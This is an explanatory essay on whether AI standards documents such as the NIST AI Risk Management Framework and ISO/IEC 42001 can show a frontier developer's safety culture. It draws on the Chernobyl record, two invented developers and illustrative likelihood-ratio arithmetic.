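# Can Current AI Standards Documents Be Used to Judge a Developer's Safety Culture?

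## Safety culture, and what it takes to judge it from a document

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities and habits that determine how people in an organisation act when safety conflicts with speed, cost or rank. Nuclear safety experts coined the term in the 1980s, and railways, airlines and hospitals later adopted it. Banks use the term "risk culture" for nearly the same thing. Researchers and officials have recently begun to ask about the safety culture of frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

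Regulators, auditors and large customers have practical reasons to ask about a developer's safety culture. The developer's own staff are usually the first to learn that a new model behaves badly in testing. Whether their finding delays the release or is quietly dropped depends a good deal on how the developer treats people who raise problems. Outsiders don't see that treatment, so they have to rely mostly on the policies the developer publishes and a handful of standards and commitments to compare those policies with.

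Four sets of documents are the usual candidates for judging a developer's safety culture. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023 and is now revising it. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles, reviews and records by which an organisation steers its AI work. A firm can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard's requirements.

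The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit they co-hosted in Seoul. Companies sign them voluntarily, and the text provides no penalty for breaking them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since published briefs and technical reports on managing severe risks from AI. The industry wrote this guidance for itself, and it has no legal force.

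Whether a reader can use any of these standards documents to tell a developer with a sound safety culture from one without depends on how much of a culture is written down, and on how much meeting a requirement should change the reader's view of the developer.

### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident later that year. The term spread before there was an agreed meaning, and the panel returned to it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). The foreword acknowledges that the earlier reports had left the term open to interpretation and had given no guidance on how to assess it.

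The 1991 definition describes safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives safety issues, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". "Characteristics and attitudes" covers both how an organisation is built and how its people think, so neither a good organisation chart nor a conscientious workforce is enough alone. Elsewhere in the text, "overriding" means that safety comes before production targets and project schedules if they conflict.

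Later definitions vary. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote a newer IAEA wording that adds behaviours to the characteristics and attitudes. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, says in *What is safety culture?* that there is no universal definition and lists several, beginning with "the way we do things around here". The definition at the head of this section stays close to the IAEA's "overriding priority" and emphasises moments when safety conflicts with other goals, because a sound organisation and an unsound one can look much the same when there is no deadline.

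### What is written, what is said and what people do

The first account of Chernobyl relied on Soviet testimony that put nearly all the blame on operators who broke the rules. In 1992 the IAEA's panel revised that account with better information and found that the rules had allowed several of the supposed violations. For example, staff had blocked the emergency core cooling system before the test. The 1986 report called this a breach of procedure, but the plant's procedures permitted it with the Chief Engineer's approval, which he had given. The reactor then ran at half power for about eleven hours with this protection switched off, far longer than the test needed. The panel did not think the blocking caused the accident, but it took those eleven hours as a sign that safety culture was absent, which an inspector checking only for the Chief Engineer's approval would have missed.

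The panel also found that Soviet regulations already included many of the things a safety culture calls for, but nobody enforced them. In 1983 engineers at a similar plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, discovered that inserting the control rods, which should have cut the reactor's power, could briefly raise it. The chief engineering organisation told the other plants about the problem and announced that it would restrict how far operators could pull the rods out. It never did, and the problem seems to have been forgotten. Three years later the same defect probably contributed decisively to the explosion at Chernobyl.

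These cases show three things that an outside judge has to distinguish: written policy, such as the rule that let the Chief Engineer approve the blocking; stated values and intentions, such as the promise to restrict the rods; and what people do under pressure. On the night of the accident, for example, the operators could not bring the reactor back to the 700 megawatts the test called for, so they changed the conditions on the spot and continued at 200.

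Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist whom nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes at length, groups rules, policies and visible behaviour together as "artifacts" and distinguishes them from the values an organisation professes. He advises looking for conflicts between the two and then finding out what is driving the behaviour. This works well for someone inside the company, but an outsider needs to split the artifacts further, because policies are often public and behaviour mostly is not. Frank answers from managers would not make up for being unable to observe behaviour. Caroline Pike, who advises on safety culture at the IAEA, says in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* that culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously", so a manager can describe it wrongly in good faith.

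The 1991 panel thought the problem was hard but manageable. It argued that attitudes are intangible but produce tangible signs, and that the main task is to find signs that reveal the underlying attitudes. Two of its warnings apply directly to AI standards. The first is that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. The second is its prediction that everyone who reads a description of good safety culture will reply, "But this is what we do already". If every organisation recognises itself in a description, readers cannot use that description to tell the organisations apart.

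The IAEA therefore sends teams to nuclear sites. According to Scholefield and colleagues, these teams review documents and procedures, interview staff about their attitudes to safety and understanding of the risks, and examine how information and resources move through the organisation. Scholefield and colleagues also report calls for similar audits at AI developers. Other tools for assessing culture include bank supervisors' inspections and the nuclear industry's lists of healthy traits. Someone without access to a developer's sites and staff has to work from the text of a standard and whatever the developer shows in response.

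### Process requirements and result requirements

Most clauses in a standard are either process requirements or result requirements. A process requirement specifies that a policy, role, activity or record must exist, but not how well it must work. A result requirement specifies an observable result, or a level, that the organisation must reach.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the American framework that lists what organisations should achieve, contains both. Clause GOVERN 4.1, the process requirement closest to safety culture, calls for policies and practices to foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset" among those who design, build and use AI. The mindset is the aim, but the clause requires only the policies and practices. A developer could meet it with a paragraph in the staff handbook and an annual training session, regardless of how staff responded to either.

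Clause MEASURE 2.6 is a result requirement. The developer has to demonstrate before deployment that a system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance and that the system can fail safely. Tests could prove such a claim false, which is an improvement over GOVERN 4.1. But under MAP 1.5 each organisation sets and documents its own risk tolerance, so a reckless developer with a generous tolerance can pass with a system that a careful developer would hold back. NIST left the level open on purpose. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), NIST's Elham Tabassi explained that the framework recommends no safety thresholds because methods of assessing and reducing risk vary so widely.

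A fixed number set from outside would remove that weakness, but it can introduce another. Operators at Chernobyl had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, a quantity known as the operating reactivity margin. According to the IAEA, the staff apparently believed that any arrangement of the rods was safe as long as they respected this minimum. In fact, rods drawn up to the edge of the core could not cut the power quickly, no matter how many of them counted toward the margin. The control room also gave operators no convenient reading of the margin, and on the night of the accident they fell below it, probably without knowing. The plant did not set the limit to suit itself, but the limit measured only part of what mattered for safety, and operators could barely monitor it.

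Process requirements have merits too. They suit firms of very different sizes, auditors can check them cheaply, and they go out of date more slowly than technical limits in a field where the technology changes every few months. The 1991 definition treats the organisational framework as one of the two components of safety culture, the other being how staff respond to it. A developer with no channel for reporting concerns has a problem that good character cannot fix. But the existence of a channel does not show how staff respond to it.

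### A test for a clause

To support a verdict on safety culture, a clause has to meet four conditions:

1. It specifies what to look for.
2. It specifies what evidence counts.
3. It specifies what level is enough.
4. Unsound developers fail it more often than sound ones do.

An assessor can check the first three by reading. If the object is vague, two assessors will look at different things. If the clause doesn't specify the evidence, the developer will choose evidence that favors it. If the clause sets no level, the verdict depends on how strict the assessor is or, as with MEASURE 2.6, how strict the developer is.

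The fourth condition concerns discrimination, the extent to which a test's result differs between sound and unsound developers. Reading documents cannot establish this, because it is a fact about companies. Ideally, someone would take developers whose culture is already known from other evidence and count how many sound and unsound ones pass. Failing that, the best guide is how much passing the test demands of a developer. A policy takes a few days to draft, so an unsound developer can produce one as easily as a sound one. Holding back a finished model for a month while competitors release theirs is expensive, and a company that does not care about the reason for the delay will seldom do it.

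GOVERN 4.1 does poorly by this measure. Its object is fairly clear, but the clause names no evidence and sets no level beyond policies being "in place", and an unsound developer can easily comply. By contrast, the IAEA's 1991 text has an appendix of questions for nuclear operators, including whether anyone can identify cases in which a person's attitude to safety was a significant factor in approving or rejecting a promotion to management. Both the object, promotion decisions, and the evidence, actual cases, are specific. The question still sets no level, so it is unclear whether one case in ten years would be enough. But a company in which safety never affected a promotion would have to invent cases to answer yes, and some of its staff would know they were false.

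A clause can fail all four conditions and still belong in a good document. NIST says the actions in its framework are not a checklist, and the IAEA's panel offered its questions for self-examination and warned against treating them as yes-or-no questions. A company that wants to improve can get a lot from a vague prompt because it will interpret the prompt honestly, but the four conditions matter when someone else wants to use the company's answers as proof.

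### Two invented developers

Suppose two fictional companies, Calder and Marlow, have identical policies on reporting safety concerns. Any employee may report a concern about a model to a named officer, anonymously if they like. The officer must reply within ten working days, the board receives a summary every quarter, and the company forbids retaliation. Each company trains its staff on the policy once a year and keeps attendance records.

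At Calder, reports have delayed releases. Last spring an evaluator found that a model gave usable help with a dangerous task when users phrased the request in a certain way, and the company delayed the launch by five weeks to fix it. The evaluator now leads a team. At Marlow, the officer also answers every report within ten days, but the three people who filed serious reports have since been passed over for promotion. Their managers came to think of them as difficult, though nobody ordered that they be punished. Colleagues have noticed the missed promotions, and few people file anything now.

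The two differ in speak-up culture, the degree to which staff raise safety concerns without fear and see them acted on. An assessor checking a process requirement on reporting would pass both. Marlow might even leave the better impression, since its register shows fewer open concerns and no missed deadlines.

The IAEA's appendix contains questions on this subject, some more revealing than others. One is whether junior staff have a way to report concerns directly to the plant manager, and whether they know about it. Adapted to an AI company, both Calder and Marlow would answer yes. Another is whether people who pass on such concerns receive rewards and public recognition, and the two companies' answers to this would differ. A third is whether managers use a safety-related delay to show that safety comes first, and only Calder's managers have a delay to point to. Marlow would also have to answer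 yes to the question of whether attitude to safety affects promotions, even though the effect there was in the wrong direction. This is one reason to take seriously the IAEA's warning against yes-or-no answers.

An assessor could quickly tell Calder from Marlow by checking release logs and promotion records and talking privately with staff, but no amount of time studying the policy the two share would be enough.

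### How much a pass should change a reader's mind

Probability theory gives a way to put a size on this. The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability of that result if the developer is sound, divided by its probability if the developer is unsound. A ratio of 1 means that the result carries no information. To use the ratio, a reader starts from a prior (their estimate before seeing the result), expresses it as odds and multiplies:

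odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The rates that follow only illustrate the arithmetic and do not come from any count of real developers. The division into sound and unsound is also a simplification, since a large company can have a careful research team and a careless product team.

A reader who considers a developer equally likely to be sound or unsound can picture 100 developers of each type. The first clause requires a written policy on reporting concerns. If 95 of the sound developers and 80 of the unsound ones pass, then 95 of the 175 passes come from sound developers, so a pass raises the reader's probability that a developer is sound from 50% to 54%. Only 5 of the 25 developers that fail are sound, so a failure lowers that probability from 50% to 20%.

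The second clause requires evidence that staff reports have delayed or changed a release. Suppose 70 of the sound developers and 10 of the unsound ones can show this. The sound developers that fail may have had no report in the period serious enough to affect a release. Of the 80 passes, 70 come from sound developers, so a pass raises the reader's estimate that a developer is sound from 50% to 87.5%.

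| Illustrative clause | Sound developers that pass | Unsound developers that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of being sound after a pass | Chance of being sound after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reporting policy exists | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |
| Reports have delayed or changed releases | 70% | 10% | 7 | 87.5% | 25% |

As the last column shows, failing the weak clause is slightly stronger evidence that a developer is unsound than failing the strong one, because hardly any sound developer lacks a written policy. A regulator can therefore use a weak clause as a minimum requirement and treat a missing policy as a serious warning. But only 25 of the 200 developers fail. The reader learns almost nothing from the clause about the other 175, of which 80 are unsound, and these are the developers whose certificates and compliance statements a customer is likely to see.

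The reader's initial confidence matters less than one might expect. A reader who starts at 80% moves to about 83% after a pass on the weak clause and to about 97% after a pass on the strong one.

A strong clause can also weaken once a pass brings a contract or lighter inspection, because an unsound developer then has a motive to stage a pass. Marlow could delay a minor update for a week over a trivial report and file the paperwork. If half of the unsound developers learned to do this, the likelihood ratio would drop from 7 to 1.4, and a pass would raise the reader's confidence that a developer is sound from 50% to only 58%. The condition about evidence therefore has to cover who selects the cases as well as what they contain. An assessor who picks releases at random and asks what happened before each one is much harder to fool than one who accepts an example the developer chose.

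### Ten passes from one compliance team

Standards contain dozens of clauses, and many weak signals sometimes add up to a strong one. If ten clauses each had the weak clause's pass rates and were independent, about 60% of sound developers would pass all ten, compared with only about 11% of unsound ones. The ratios would multiply, and 1.1875 to the tenth power is about 5.6. Passing all ten would therefore move the reader from 50% to 85%, almost as far as passing the single strong clause would.

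Independence here means that, among unsound developers, those that pass the first clause are no more likely than the rest to pass the second, and that the same holds among sound developers. This is hardly believable for paperwork, because the people at Marlow who wrote a good reporting policy can also write the training plan, the role descriptions, the review schedule and the incident procedure. They may well do it in the same month from the same template, so all ten clauses detect whether the compliance team is competent.

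At the extreme, every developer that passes one clause passes them all. Then 95% of sound developers and 80% of unsound ones pass the full set, so the ratio stays at 1.19, and ten passes leave the reader 54% confident that the developer is sound, the same as after one pass. A milder assumption raises that confidence only slightly. If developers that pass the first clause go on to pass each further clause 99% of the time when sound and 98% of the time when unsound, the ratio for all ten is about 1.3, and the reader's confidence rises to 57%.

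Fixing this takes evidence held by different people, not more clauses of the same sort. Engineering logs record release dates, personnel files record promotions, and junior staff can report their own views. A compliance team does not fully control any of these sources. Two clauses with a likelihood ratio of 2 each, based on records that different people keep for different purposes, would raise a reader's confidence in the developer's safety culture from 50% to 80% if the clauses were independent.

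## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The NIST framework is the oldest of the four sets of documents. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to work with companies and public bodies on a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST held three workshops, issued a request for information and took public comments on two drafts before releasing the final version. The framework is for anyone who designs, builds, deploys or uses AI, in any industry. The same text applies to a frontier developer and to a hospital that buys scheduling software, which is a large part of why it is so hard for an organization to fall short of it.

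### Functions, categories and "outcomes"

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) opens with general guidance on AI risk and then sets out the Core, which groups an organisation's risk management work under four functions. Govern covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, division of responsibility, training and culture. Under Map, staff establish what a system is for, whom it might affect and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking risks over time, and Manage covers responding to them, from fixing a fault to switching a system off.

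Each function has categories, and each category has numbered subcategories, such as GOVERN 4.1, which an organisation can compare with its own practice. In *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, a cross-reference between the framework and a list of corporate AI controls, Saxton (2026) counts 72 subcategories, 19 of them under Govern.

NIST says the Core provides "outcomes and actions", and it phrases the subcategories as things already achieved. The achievement is usually that a practice exists. Nine of the 19 subcategories in Govern say that policies, processes, practices or mechanisms are "in place" for some purpose, so they are process requirements worded as results. One exception is GOVERN 2.1, which says that responsibilities for AI risk are clear to people throughout the organisation. An assessor could check this by asking ten engineers whom they would tell about a dangerous test result.

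The category headings sometimes set a higher standard than the subcategories beneath them. GOVERN 1 refers to policies "implemented effectively", and GOVERN 4 to teams "committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk". Commitment is a fact about people, and it differs between Calder and Marlow, the two invented developers with identical reporting policies. But the three subcategories of GOVERN 4 divide the commitment into policies, documents and practices, so an assessor could mark all three as met without learning whether anyone is committed.

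NIST seems to expect a good culture to follow from structure. It writes that organisations should benefit from "a purpose-driven culture" after they put the structures and processes of Govern in place, and that senior leaders set the tone. Such structures may often lead to a good culture, but an assessor who checks only the structures is assuming that they did.

NIST says that risk management needs the right culture and incentives to be effective, and that using the framework alone will not bring these about. It also lists a better organisational culture among the benefits users can expect, but the same chapter leaves measuring the framework's effectiveness to future work. So a customer who treats adoption of the framework as proof of a sound culture claims more for it than NIST does.

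### The clauses closest to safety culture

The "safety-first mindset" of GOVERN 4.1 resembles the IAEA's "overriding priority", but the clause doesn't address conflicts between safety and other goals, including what safety takes priority over or who decides when a deadline is at stake. The word "practices" gives a strict assessor a limited basis for asking to observe what people do, but the clause sets no minimum standard that would rule out a yearly training session.

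GOVERN 4.2 is more demanding because it describes an activity, in which teams document the risks and potential impacts of the technology they work on and "communicate about the impacts more broadly". Risk assessments, test reports and whatever the developer publishes with a model are fairly obvious evidence of this. But NIST does not specify the level required, such as how complete the documents must be, whether they must exist before the release decision, or how widely the impacts must be communicated. The second half of the sentence also mentions only impacts, not risks. Under a literal reading, a developer could comply by recording in an internal file that its model gives usable help with a dangerous task and publishing an essay on the model's effects on office work.

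GOVERN 4.3 calls for practices "to enable AI testing, identification of incidents, and information sharing". This is weaker than requiring developers to run tests or act on the results. The clause sets no minimum amount of testing, no definition of an incident and no deadline for reporting one, and it does not specify who shares information with whom. A developer could satisfy it with an empty incident register, even if staff have stopped reporting. MANAGE 4.3 is stronger because it says that the organisation tells relevant people, including affected communities, about incidents and follows its processes for tracking and responding to them. If a developer hid a single incident from the people it harmed, that would show a failure to do this, but an outsider would first have to find out about the incident.

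Under GOVERN 2.3, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" in developing and deploying AI systems. This guards against releases that nobody in particular approved. Minutes or a signed release decision would be natural evidence. But the clause covers only who is responsible for a decision and sets no standard for how well it is made. A chief executive who overrules the safety team and launches on schedule still meets the requirement by signing the release decision. The Chief Engineer's approval at Chernobyl is a similar case.

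NIST names no specific records for any of these clauses, so an assessor has to infer them from the wording. Any developer, whatever its safety culture, could assemble the records in the middle column below within a few weeks. The records in the right column would be harder to stage, but none of the four clauses calls for them.

| Clause | Records that would satisfy the wording | Records that would reveal more |
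|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 4.1 | A safety policy and a training register | Releases that staff concerns delayed or changed |
| GOVERN 4.2 | A risk report published with the model | Earlier drafts, with the findings that managers took out |
| GOVERN 4.3 | A test plan and an incident register | Incidents that staff describe in private, checked against the register |
| GOVERN 2.3 | An executive's signature on the release decision | Cases in which executives gave up time or revenue because of a risk |

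The framework does contain one passage about giving something up, in the introductory chapters rather than the Core. NIST says that where a system presents unacceptable risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. Its examples of unacceptable risk are imminent significant harm, severe harm already under way and catastrophic risks.

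This passage is the closest the framework comes to saying that safety overrides other goals. If a developer had stopped work on a valuable model, outsiders would have real evidence that it puts safety first. But the passage leaves the developer to judge whether a risk is catastrophic and when it is "sufficiently managed", so a developer that has never stopped work can always say that the condition for stopping never arose.

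### What the Playbook adds

NIST also publishes the Playbook, an online companion that suggests ways to carry out each subcategory. Its entry on the safety-first mindset, which myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-4.1* reproduces, is much more concrete than the clause.

The entry describes "three lines of defense", in which separate teams are responsible for development, risk management and auditing, so that the people who want to ship a system are not the only ones who check it. For firms too small to have three teams, the entry suggests "effective challenge", in which experts question important design decisions and have enough authority and standing to get them changed. It also recommends red-teaming, in which outsiders, or staff independent of the system's builders, attack a system under stress to find its weaknesses.

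Five suggested actions follow the clause. An organisation should involve its legal, compliance and risk staff from the start of design, promote effective challenge to reduce groupthink, reward a safety-first mindset, protect whistleblowers who report serious problems, and build harm prevention into every stage of a system's life. These suggestions describe what separates a sound developer from an unsound one much better than the clause does. Rewards matter especially because staff learn what a company values by watching who gets promoted.

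All five actions begin with the word "establish", though, and four of the five call for policies. A company can establish a policy of rewarding safety-first thinking without ever rewarding anyone. The entry's documentation questions are similarly limited. They cover, for instance, whether the organisation has documented its processes for reporting incidents and near-misses, and whether those documents are available. None covers how many near-misses operators reported last year or what happened to the people who reported them. One question does cover whether information-sharing practices are "widely followed", so that teams can avoid repeating failed designs. An assessor would have to talk to staff to answer it properly.

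The Playbook has no pass mark because users choose what to take from it. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions" as suit them, so two developers could both truthfully say they use the Playbook without having any action in common. NIST also accepts that some organisations will select from among the Core's categories and subcategories. A developer that satisfies 30 of the 72 subcategories can adopt only those 30 and report that it applies the framework. An unsound developer will tend to leave out the clauses that would embarrass it, so a customer needs to know what it left out as well as what it claims.

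A stricter version might come from the first item in the entry's reference list, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance to banks on the risks of relying on models. According to Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), SR 26-2 replaced it on 17 April 2026. Like the NIST framework, SR 26-2 is non-binding, but bank supervisors can visit and ask who challenged a model and what changed as a result. The NIST framework takes vocabulary from banking but has no such supervisors, and the guide notes that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule.

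### Calder and Marlow under GOVERN 4.1

Both invented developers pass GOVERN 4.1 on the strength of their shared reporting policy and their training records.

Passing GOVERN 4.1 is probably even weaker evidence than passing the earlier example clause, which requires a written reporting policy, because GOVERN 4.1 doesn't specify which policy a developer needs. Almost any document that encourages careful thought would do. If 97 of 100 sound developers and 90 of 100 unsound ones could produce one, a pass would raise a reader's confidence that a developer is sound from 50% to about 52%. These rates are again illustrative, but it is hard to think of realistic ones that would make the clause informative.

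The Playbook is less useful than one might hope for distinguishing the two companies. Both already forbid retaliation, so both can show whistleblower protection on paper. Either could hire a red team next month. Marlow could also adopt a good policy on effective challenge, written by its compliance staff.

The Playbook's explanation of effective challenge would distinguish the two companies, because it refers to experts with the standing to change decisions. The Calder evaluator whose finding delayed a launch has since gained standing, while the people who filed serious reports at Marlow have lost it. An assessor could see the difference in an afternoon by asking each company who last changed a release decision and then looking up that person's career. But the assessor would be using the Playbook as a source of ideas for an investigation, and either company can say it follows NIST without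 submitting to one.

In an appendix on how people work with AI systems, NIST suggests that it may be useful to collect data on how often, and why, people overrule a deployed system's output. A count of how often evaluators overrule a release plan would provide similar evidence about a developer's safety culture, but GOVERN 4 does not include one.

### Profiles, including the one for generative AI

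The framework's profiles could supply the missing detail. A profile adapts the Core to a particular setting, such as hiring, or to a technology that many industries share. An organisation can write a Current Profile of how it manages AI risk today and a Target Profile of how it wants to manage it, then compare them to find gaps. In principle, a regulator or a large customer could write a target profile for frontier developers that specifies the evidence and level expected for each clause. NIST leaves room for this because it prescribes no template, but a developer is not required to accept the result.

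NIST released its Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024. It covers systems that produce text, images and other content, including those made by frontier developers. NIST says that the public working group behind the profile limited itself to governance, content provenance (how to trace where an image or text came from), testing before deployment and incident disclosure, and that the suggested actions mainly address these topics. This focus makes the profile less specific than one might expect about how a frontier developer should treat internal warnings.

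Testing and incident disclosure bear on safety culture, because a developer that tests seriously and reports its failures probably has a healthier culture than one that does neither. The profile, however, treats them as activities to organise, and like the Playbook it offers "suggested actions" rather than requirements. An assessor can use it to ask better questions about generative AI, but it sets no minimum standard for a developer's speak-up culture. On 7 April 2026 NIST published a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. That profile is meant for infrastructure operators, who are mostly customers of the frontier developers.

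### Why NIST left the framework voluntary and open

NIST aimed for a catalogue of outcomes and approaches instead of "one-size-fits-all requirements", partly because Congress had asked for a voluntary framework. NIST also wanted a text that would apply to any AI technology in any sector, fit with the risk management an organisation already does and work under different legal regimes. Avoiding uniform requirements was sensible for such a broad document, since a testing regime strict enough for a frontier developer would be absurd for a small firm that uses AI to sort invoices.

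NIST also argued that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and warned that people can oversimplify or game the measures that exist. It thought acceptable risk depended heavily on context, and told organisations to define a "reasonable risk tolerance" wherever no established guideline applied. It conceded that, while such questions remain open, there may be settings where a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable". Catastrophic risk from frontier models is plausibly one of them, since no one has long experience of how often such harms occur.

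These arguments are stronger against setting fixed numbers than against specifying what evidence to provide. NIST could have set no thresholds and still asked organisations for cases in which a staff concern changed a decision. A small firm with no such case could explain why. This request would have made GOVERN 4.1 much more useful to outsiders, but less comfortable for the organisations NIST hoped would volunteer.

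Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, objects that an organisation can comply fully with the framework and still not know whether a system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. He proposes scoring each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. A system would be allowed to operate only if its lowest score reached a threshold set for that country and use. The criticism is fair, though "comply fully" suggests more definite requirements than the framework has. His proposal would address system safety rather than safety culture, because none of the five scores measures how a developer treats its staff. Marlow could submit a system that passes this year while losing the staff who would have noticed problems in the next one.

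The lack of a pass mark is also why nobody can hold an official NIST certificate for AI risk management. CompliancePoint's *NIST AI RMF 101*, a consultancy's guide, notes that the framework has no formal certification, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 does. Some private bodies offer their own. The RAI Institute, for example, runs a certification programme that it says incorporates the framework's concepts. Such a certificate could be rigorous, but that would depend on the institute's own criteria and assessors. A reader who sees "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" in a developer's documents should ask who made the judgement (often the developer itself), which subcategories they covered and what evidence they saw.

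### The revision since July 2025

The framework dates from January 2023, before most of the frontier developers' safety policies existed. NIST planned from the start to keep it current and promised a formal review with outside input by 2028, but that date moved up for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House gave NIST tasks that included removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a notice at the top of the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023).

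More than a year later, NIST had still not finished the revision. Its website described a revised version as in progress in August 2026, and Saxton was still using version 1.0 when he checked his cross-reference on 10 November. A developer that cites the framework in late 2026 is therefore citing the 2023 text. The next version may have a different title. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and by 22 October "super intelligence" had appeared in NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026). That bulletin announced a draft on a different subject, managing technology risk across an enterprise, with updated sections on risk culture.

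None of the three removals changes the wording of GOVERN 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 or 2.3, so the revision could leave the clauses closest to safety culture as vague as they are now. It could, however, weaken GOVERN 3, the neighbouring category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Under its first subcategory, a diverse team informs decisions about AI risk, with diversity covering disciplines, experience and expertise as well as demographics. NIST's stated reason is that such teams share ideas and assumptions more openly and so have more chances to notice problems. Assessors will lose little if NIST changes only the vocabulary, but if it deletes the category, they will lose one of the few clauses in Govern about who takes part in a decision.

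## ISO/IEC 42001 and what its certificate attests

A developer can adopt as little of the NIST framework as it likes and still claim to follow it. ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter in form. To claim conformity, a firm must meet all the requirements in the standard's main clauses, and an outside auditor can find that it falls short. None of the other three sets of documents comes with an outside verdict like this. What the verdict reveals about safety culture depends on what the requirements cover and which part of the company the auditor examines.

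### Seven clauses and 38 controls

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an unaltered national edition of the international text. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, roughly in the order a firm would build a management system. Under clause 4, the firm identifies who has a stake in its AI work and decides which part of the company the management system will cover. Under clause 5, top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, in which the firm sets criteria for acceptable risk and defines how it will assess risks, treat them and study the effects of its AI systems on people and society. Clause 7 covers resources, skills, communication and records. The firm carries out its plans under clause 8, checks them through monitoring, internal audits and management reviews under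 clause 9, and corrects failures under clause 10.

ISO uses the same clause titles and much of the same wording in its other management standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A firm that holds one of those certificates already has an internal audit programme and a corrective action procedure, and can extend both to AI.

Annex A adds 38 controls (measures that change a risk or keep it at its current level) in nine groups, which range from AI policies to dealings with customers. Twenty-five require the organisation to "document" something, such as its data sources or its deployment plan. A few require more, such as A.6.2.5, under which the organisation must ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment", so a release that broke the organisation's own rules would violate it.

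A firm does not have to use all 38 controls in Annex A. It first assesses its risks, then chooses the controls it needs and checks them against the annex to make sure it has not left out anything necessary. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A firm can exclude a control that it judged unnecessary in its own risk assessment, and it can design its own controls. Google Cloud's compliance page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, accurately says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the standard "light on detail".

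Two certified developers can therefore have different controls. A frontier developer could argue that it doesn't need the control on reporting concerns, though an auditor would probably object. A customer who wants to know what a certificate covers also needs the Statement of Applicability, but the standard requires firms to show their list of necessary controls to interested parties only "as appropriate".

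The firm also writes the criteria that Clause 6.1.1 requires for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable risks, and managers it designates approve whatever risk remains. NIST's risk tolerance has the same weakness. The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which a firm carries out its plans and achieves the results it planned, so a developer with modest plans can still be fully effective.

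ISO/IEC 42001 is better than the NIST framework on evidence, though, because it specifies records that the firm must keep, including the results of every risk assessment, internal audit, management review and corrective action. An auditor doesn't have to infer from the wording what to request.

### Culture, leadership and bad news

The word "culture" appears four times in the standard, never in a sentence with "shall", the verb ISO uses for requirements. Two uses concern the world outside the firm. A note to clause 4.1 lists culture among the external conditions a firm might consider, and the guidance on social impact lists it among the things AI can affect. The third use, in the guidance on AI policy, recommends that the firm's "values and culture" inform the policy. Only the fourth, in a note to clause 5.1 on leadership, comes close to safety culture. According to the note, establishing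 and modelling a culture of responsible AI work "can be an important demonstration of commitment and leadership". Notes explain a clause without adding requirements, so an auditor cannot fail a firm for ignoring this one.

The requirements of 5.1 are easier to meet. Top management has to demonstrate commitment in eight ways, including providing resources, communicating the importance of effective AI management and promoting continual improvement. A budget and a few messages from the chief executive would meet much of this. None of the eight covers a conflict between safety and a deadline. One requires the AI policy to be compatible with the organisation's "strategic direction", which is sensible, since staff would soon ignore a policy at odds with the strategy, but a company whose strategy is to release first can also write a compatible policy. The IAEA's 1991 definition made safety an overriding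 priority, whereas the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 refers to "the appropriate balance between governance mechanisms and innovation".

The definition of "top management" further narrows the leadership clause (5.1). If the management system covers only part of an organisation, the term means the people who run that part. The head of a product division can then satisfy 5.1 even if the chief executive decides when new models ship.

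Clause 7.3, on awareness, requires everyone who works under the firm's control to know the AI policy, how they contribute to the management system, and the implications of not conforming. An auditor could test this by questioning engineers at random. Marlow's engineers would do well, because they know the reporting policy. They also know what happened to the three colleagues who used it, but the clause does not cover the implications of speaking up.

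Clause 10.2, on corrective action, is the most demanding of these passages. A firm that fails to meet a requirement must correct the failure, deal with the consequences, determine the causes, look for similar cases and later review whether the fix worked. It must also keep evidence of each failure and the results of the correction. These records show how a firm responds to its failures. At the Soviet plants, a follow-up review before the Chernobyl explosion would have shown that nobody had imposed the promised limit on control rods.

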